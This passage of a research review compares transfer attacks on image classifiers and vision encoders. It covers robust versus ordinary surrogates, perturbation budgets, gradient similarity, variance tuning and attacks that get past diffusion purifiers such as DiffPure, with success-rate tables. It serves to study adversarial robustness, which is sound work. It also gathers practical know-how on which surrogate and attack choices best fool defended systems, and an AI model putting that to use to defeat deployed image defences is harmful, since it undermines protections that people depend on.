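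Wang, Zheng and colleagues report that, at 16/255, PGD from a robust Swin-B fooled four ordinary networks on an average of 78.5% of pictures, while seven attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged between 6.2% (PGD) and 71.9% (OPS). Taken at face value, this means that PGD, the simplest attack, works better with a robust surrogate than OPS, the most elaborate, does with an ordinary one.

The two averages cover different targets, though. The figure for the robust Swin-B includes attacks on the ordinary Swin-B, which succeeded on 95.6% of pictures, while the figures for ResNet-50 exclude ResNet-50 as a target. ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B are the only targets in both averages whose architecture matches neither surrogate.

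| Surrogate and attack, 16/255 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50, PGD | 8.8% | 3.0% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, P2FA | 41.0% | 16.2% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, MEF | 70.6% | 33.8% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, BFA | 71.4% | 30.6% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, OPS | 83.4% | 65.0% |
| Robust Swin-B, PGD | 68.0% | 71.4% |

PGD from the robust Swin-B and OPS from the ordinary ResNet-50 each do better on one of these two. The surrogates differ in architecture as well as training, and architecture alone can make a large difference. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran OPS from an ordinary ConvNeXt-B instead of an ordinary ResNet-50, its average rose from 71.9% to 95.5%. So the best result against ordinary targets still came from an elaborate attack using an ordinary surrogate.

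Even with these corrections, plain PGD with a robust surrogate has a very high success rate against ordinary targets at 16/255. At 4/255, both Djilani and colleagues and Fenaux and colleagues found that robust surrogates performed far worse against such targets.

### What explains the disagreement?

The dataset can't explain it, because Fenaux and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the other three studies used ImageNet images. The metric doesn't explain it either, because Awad and colleagues' robust surrogates still do better on ordinary targets after the correction for clean errors.

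The loss that Djilani and colleagues found on an undefended target may be exaggerated because the networks are closely related. Their only undefended target was a ResNet-50, and WideResNet-101-2 is a wider and deeper member of the same family. Awad and colleagues' results suggest that such pairs favour an ordinary surrogate. But Fenaux and colleagues averaged over 68 undefended networks and still found a large loss.

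The perturbation budget is the best explanation. Wang, Zheng and colleagues varied the budget while keeping the networks fixed, using four systems that answer questions about pictures. The systems used the same language model and differed only in the visual encoder, which turns the picture into features for the language model. One used CLIP, an ordinary encoder, and the other three used adversarially trained encoders.

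| Surrogate encoder and target encoder | 4/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP to itself | 35.0% | 39.6% |
| Robust encoders to CLIP | 0.8–2.4% | 28.2–31.0% |
| CLIP to robust encoders | 0.0–0.6% | 0.4–0.8% |
| Robust encoders to each other | 6.0–11.8% | 23.8–34.8% |

The robust encoders are nearly useless as surrogates for CLIP at the small budget, but at the large budget, attacks that use them are about three quarters as effective as an attack that uses CLIP's own gradients. The ordinary encoder is a poor surrogate for the robust ones at both budgets.

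A plausible reason is that ordinary networks use both visible structure, such as the outline of an animal, and faint texture that correlates with the label, while a robust network has learned to rely mostly on the structure. A perturbation of 4/255 can reverse the faint texture but barely changes the structure, so attacks built on an ordinary surrogate transfer better to an ordinary target. A perturbation of 16/255 can disturb the structure, which both types of network use.

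The strength of the adversarial training may also matter. Awad and colleagues trained with a budget of only 2/255, and their networks are far less robust than the leading models on RobustBench. Their eight adversarially trained targets kept between 11% and 19% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 4/255, while the RobustBench ResNet-50 keeps 35% under AutoAttack, a harder test. This explains why their defended targets were so easy to fool at 16/255. Light adversarial training may also make a surrogate better suited to ordinary targets than heavy adversarial training would.

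### A little robustness

Earlier work supports that last possibility. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) found that slightly robust surrogates can be much better than ordinary ones for targeted transfer attacks. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Yechao Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explained this through two properties, smoothness and gradient similarity. Smoothness is how little the surrogate's gradient changes between similar pictures, and gradient similarity is how closely the direction of that gradient matches the target's.

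Light adversarial training makes the surrogate smoother, which helps transfer. Heavier training smooths it further but also changes the features it relies on, so its gradient resembles an ordinary network's less. Transfer to ordinary targets should therefore rise at first and then fall as the training budget increases. Against robust targets, the changed features help because the target's features have changed in a similar way.

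Djilani and colleagues see these findings as complementing their own, because they studied only heavily trained models. No experiment here varies both the training budget and the attack budget on the same networks, so we cannot tell how much each contributes to Awad and colleagues' result.

### Gradient similarity

Djilani and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient and the target's for each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Robust targets had gradients more similar to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary ones, even when the robust surrogate had a very different size and architecture.

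A simple calculation shows why this matters for an attack. Let $s_i$ and $t_i$ be the entries of the surrogate's and the target's gradient. If the attacker moves every pixel value by ε along the sign of the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by roughly $\epsilon \sum_i \text{sign}(s_i)\,t_i$. An attacker with the target's own gradient would get $\epsilon \sum_i |t_i|$. If the entries follow a bell-shaped distribution, the ratio of the two is close to the cosine similarity $\rho$:

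$$\frac{\sum_i \text{sign}(s_i)\,t_i}{\sum_i |t_i|} \approx \rho$$

When the surrogate's and target's loss gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.1, one step of a transfer attack raises the target's loss about a tenth as much as one step of an attack on the target itself. Doubling the cosine doubles the effect, so even a modest difference in similarity can matter a great deal. This approximation holds only for small steps.

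Wang, Zheng and colleagues used a cruder measure, adversarial sensitivity maps, which mark each pixel value as positive, negative or insensitive, depending on whether its gradient exceeds a small threshold. Two robust classifiers have similar maps, but the similarity is near zero between two ordinary classifiers or between an ordinary and a robust one. PGD's transfer rates follow the same pattern at 4/255.

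The maps are less useful for predicting transfer between ordinary networks. OPS fooled ordinary targets on 95.5% of images at 16/255, even though the networks' maps had near-zero similarity. A map describes the gradient at the clean image, while a strong attack uses gradients from many altered images.

Awad and colleagues offer a visual explanation, based on plots of which pixels in a photograph of an ostrich mattered to two versions of DenseNet-121. The adversarially trained version relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and patches of background. Networks that all rely on the animal's shape would have similar gradients. One photograph can only illustrate this idea, but the idea fits the measurements.

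### Why averaging cannot replace a robust surrogate

Variance tuning also tries to make the surrogate's gradient more similar to the target's. To see its limits, suppose that the surrogate's gradient has three parts at right angles to each other. The first, of length $c$, points along the target's gradient. The second, of length $p$, comes from features that only the surrogate uses. The third, of length $n$, is noise that varies randomly from one nearby picture to the next. Averaging over $N$ pictures shrinks only the noise, so the cosine similarity becomes

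$$\rho = \frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2+p^2+n^2/N}}$$

In an example with an ordinary surrogate, a robust target and invented lengths of 1, 5 and 10, a single gradient has a similarity of 0.09 and an average over 21 pictures has 0.18. Averaging over more pictures cannot raise the similarity above 0.20, because the surrogate's private features are the same in every copy.

For a robust surrogate with lengths of 1, 1 and 0.5, a single gradient already has a similarity of 0.67. Averaging over 21 pictures raises this only to 0.71, because there is little noise to remove.

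Real gradients don't separate this exactly, but the example reproduces the main results at 4/255. Variance tuning helps a lot when the surrogate and target are both ordinary, because $p$ is small compared with the noise. It helps little from an ordinary surrogate to a robust target, and almost not at all from a robust surrogate to any target. With a robust surrogate, the gradient barely changes between neighbouring pictures, so the correction $V(x)$ almost vanishes and VMI-FGSM becomes nearly the same as MI-FGSM.

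Djilani and colleagues' comparison of DIM with TIM, which in their tests is DIM with blurring added, also supports this account. Blurring raises success on Swin-L from 0.88% to 1.22% when the surrogate is the ordinary WideResNet-101-2, but lowers it from 8.72% to 6.78% when the surrogate is the robust version. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-L show the same reversal. Blurring is a rough way to make an ordinary network's gradient look like a robust one's, and it does harm when the surrogate is already robust.

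### Fine-tuning an ordinary surrogate

An attacker without a suitable robust network can fine-tune an ordinary one. The distribution-relevant attack (DRA) does this with an extra penalty that pulls the surrogate's input gradient towards the direction in which an image becomes less typical of its class. An ordinary attack that follows the new gradient then moves the image away from what a person might recognise as its class, rather than along a pattern that only the surrogate has learned.

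DRA changes the surrogate-specific part of the gradient, which averaging does not change. Unlike adversarial training, it doesn't aim to make the surrogate resist attack, but both methods should produce gradients that follow the visible content of the image. LGV also retrains the surrogate, but without DRA's penalty, and it transfers well only to undefended targets.

DRA beat even OPS against the adversarially trained network in the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, but in *BlackboxBench* it weakened more than most attacks as the perturbation budget shrank. Robust surrogates depend on the budget in the same way against ordinary targets, as one would expect if both disturb visible structure. None of the studies of robust surrogates included DRA, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning an ordinary network, as DRA does, works as well as downloading a robust one.

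### Purifiers as surrogates

The same question arises for defences that clean the image. Wang, Zheng and colleagues put eight purifiers, from simple blurring to DiffPure, in front of an ordinary ResNet-50. Their attack, PGDTransfer, runs PGD through a surrogate purifier and the classifier together, averaging the gradient over five random passes at each of 40 steps. The surrogate purifier was DDIM, a fast diffusion method that needs only three denoising steps, so computing gradients through it is practical.

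At 4/255, PGD without a surrogate purifier succeeded on an average of 16.5% of pictures across the eight purifiers. PGDTransfer succeeded on 79.5%. (The paper's own averages, 25.7% and 80.4%, include the classifier with no purifier.)

The results for DiffPure separate the effect of the surrogate from that of the algorithm.

| Attack | Surrogate purifier | Success on DiffPure, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
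| PGD | None | 6.0% |
| PGDTransfer | Mean filter | 7.4% |
| PGDTransfer | Gaussian filter | 7.8% |
| DiffHammer | DDIM | 47.2% |
| DiffPGD | DDIM | 49.0% |
| DiffAttack | DDIM | 60.0% |
| PGDTransfer | DDIM | 63.6% |

The four algorithms differ by 16 points when DDIM is the surrogate, while replacing a simple filter with DDIM adds about 56 points for PGDTransfer. DiffPure already causes errors on 4.8% of clean images, so PGD without a surrogate purifier has almost no effect.

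Averaging still helps here. DiffPGD is essentially PGDTransfer with one random pass per step instead of five, and that difference accounts for the gap of nearly 15 points between them. A diffusion purifier adds fresh noise each time it runs, so its gradient has a lot of randomness that averaging can remove, while a robust classifier has none.

In these attacks, the surrogate and target systems contain the same ResNet-50, so the attacker knows the classifier exactly and has to guess only the purifier. They are therefore not full transfer attacks in the sense used elsewhere. Wang, Zheng and colleagues chose this design to isolate the purifier's contribution. It shows that purifiers share weaknesses, but not how often the attack would succeed if the classifier were also unknown.

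Zhao and colleagues' results partly fill that gap, at a larger budget. At 16/255, the attack that harmed DiffPure most in their study used an adversarially trained surrogate and no purifier. A robust surrogate therefore seems to help against diffusion purifiers too, probably because its perturbations follow broad structure that survives purification.

### The target's own training

A robust surrogate works better against some robust targets than others. In Wang, Zheng and colleagues' tests at 4/255, PGD attacks crafted on the robust Swin-B fooled ViT-B on 13.6% of images, ResNet-50 on 7.0% and ConvNeXt-B on 2.2%. Different teams had adversarially trained the three targets with different methods, and the one used for ConvNeXt-B was newer and more elaborate.

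Part of the difference arises because ViT-B is more vulnerable than ConvNeXt-B. PGD with full access succeeded on 42.0% of pictures for ViT-B and 14.2% for ConvNeXt-B. But the attack from Swin-B succeeded about a third as often as PGD with full access on ViT-B, and only about 15% as often on ConvNeXt-B. ConvNeXt-B therefore has fewer weaknesses and shares a smaller proportion of them with Swin-B. ViT-B and Swin-B are both transformers trained with the same published recipe, which may explain why they have more weaknesses in common.
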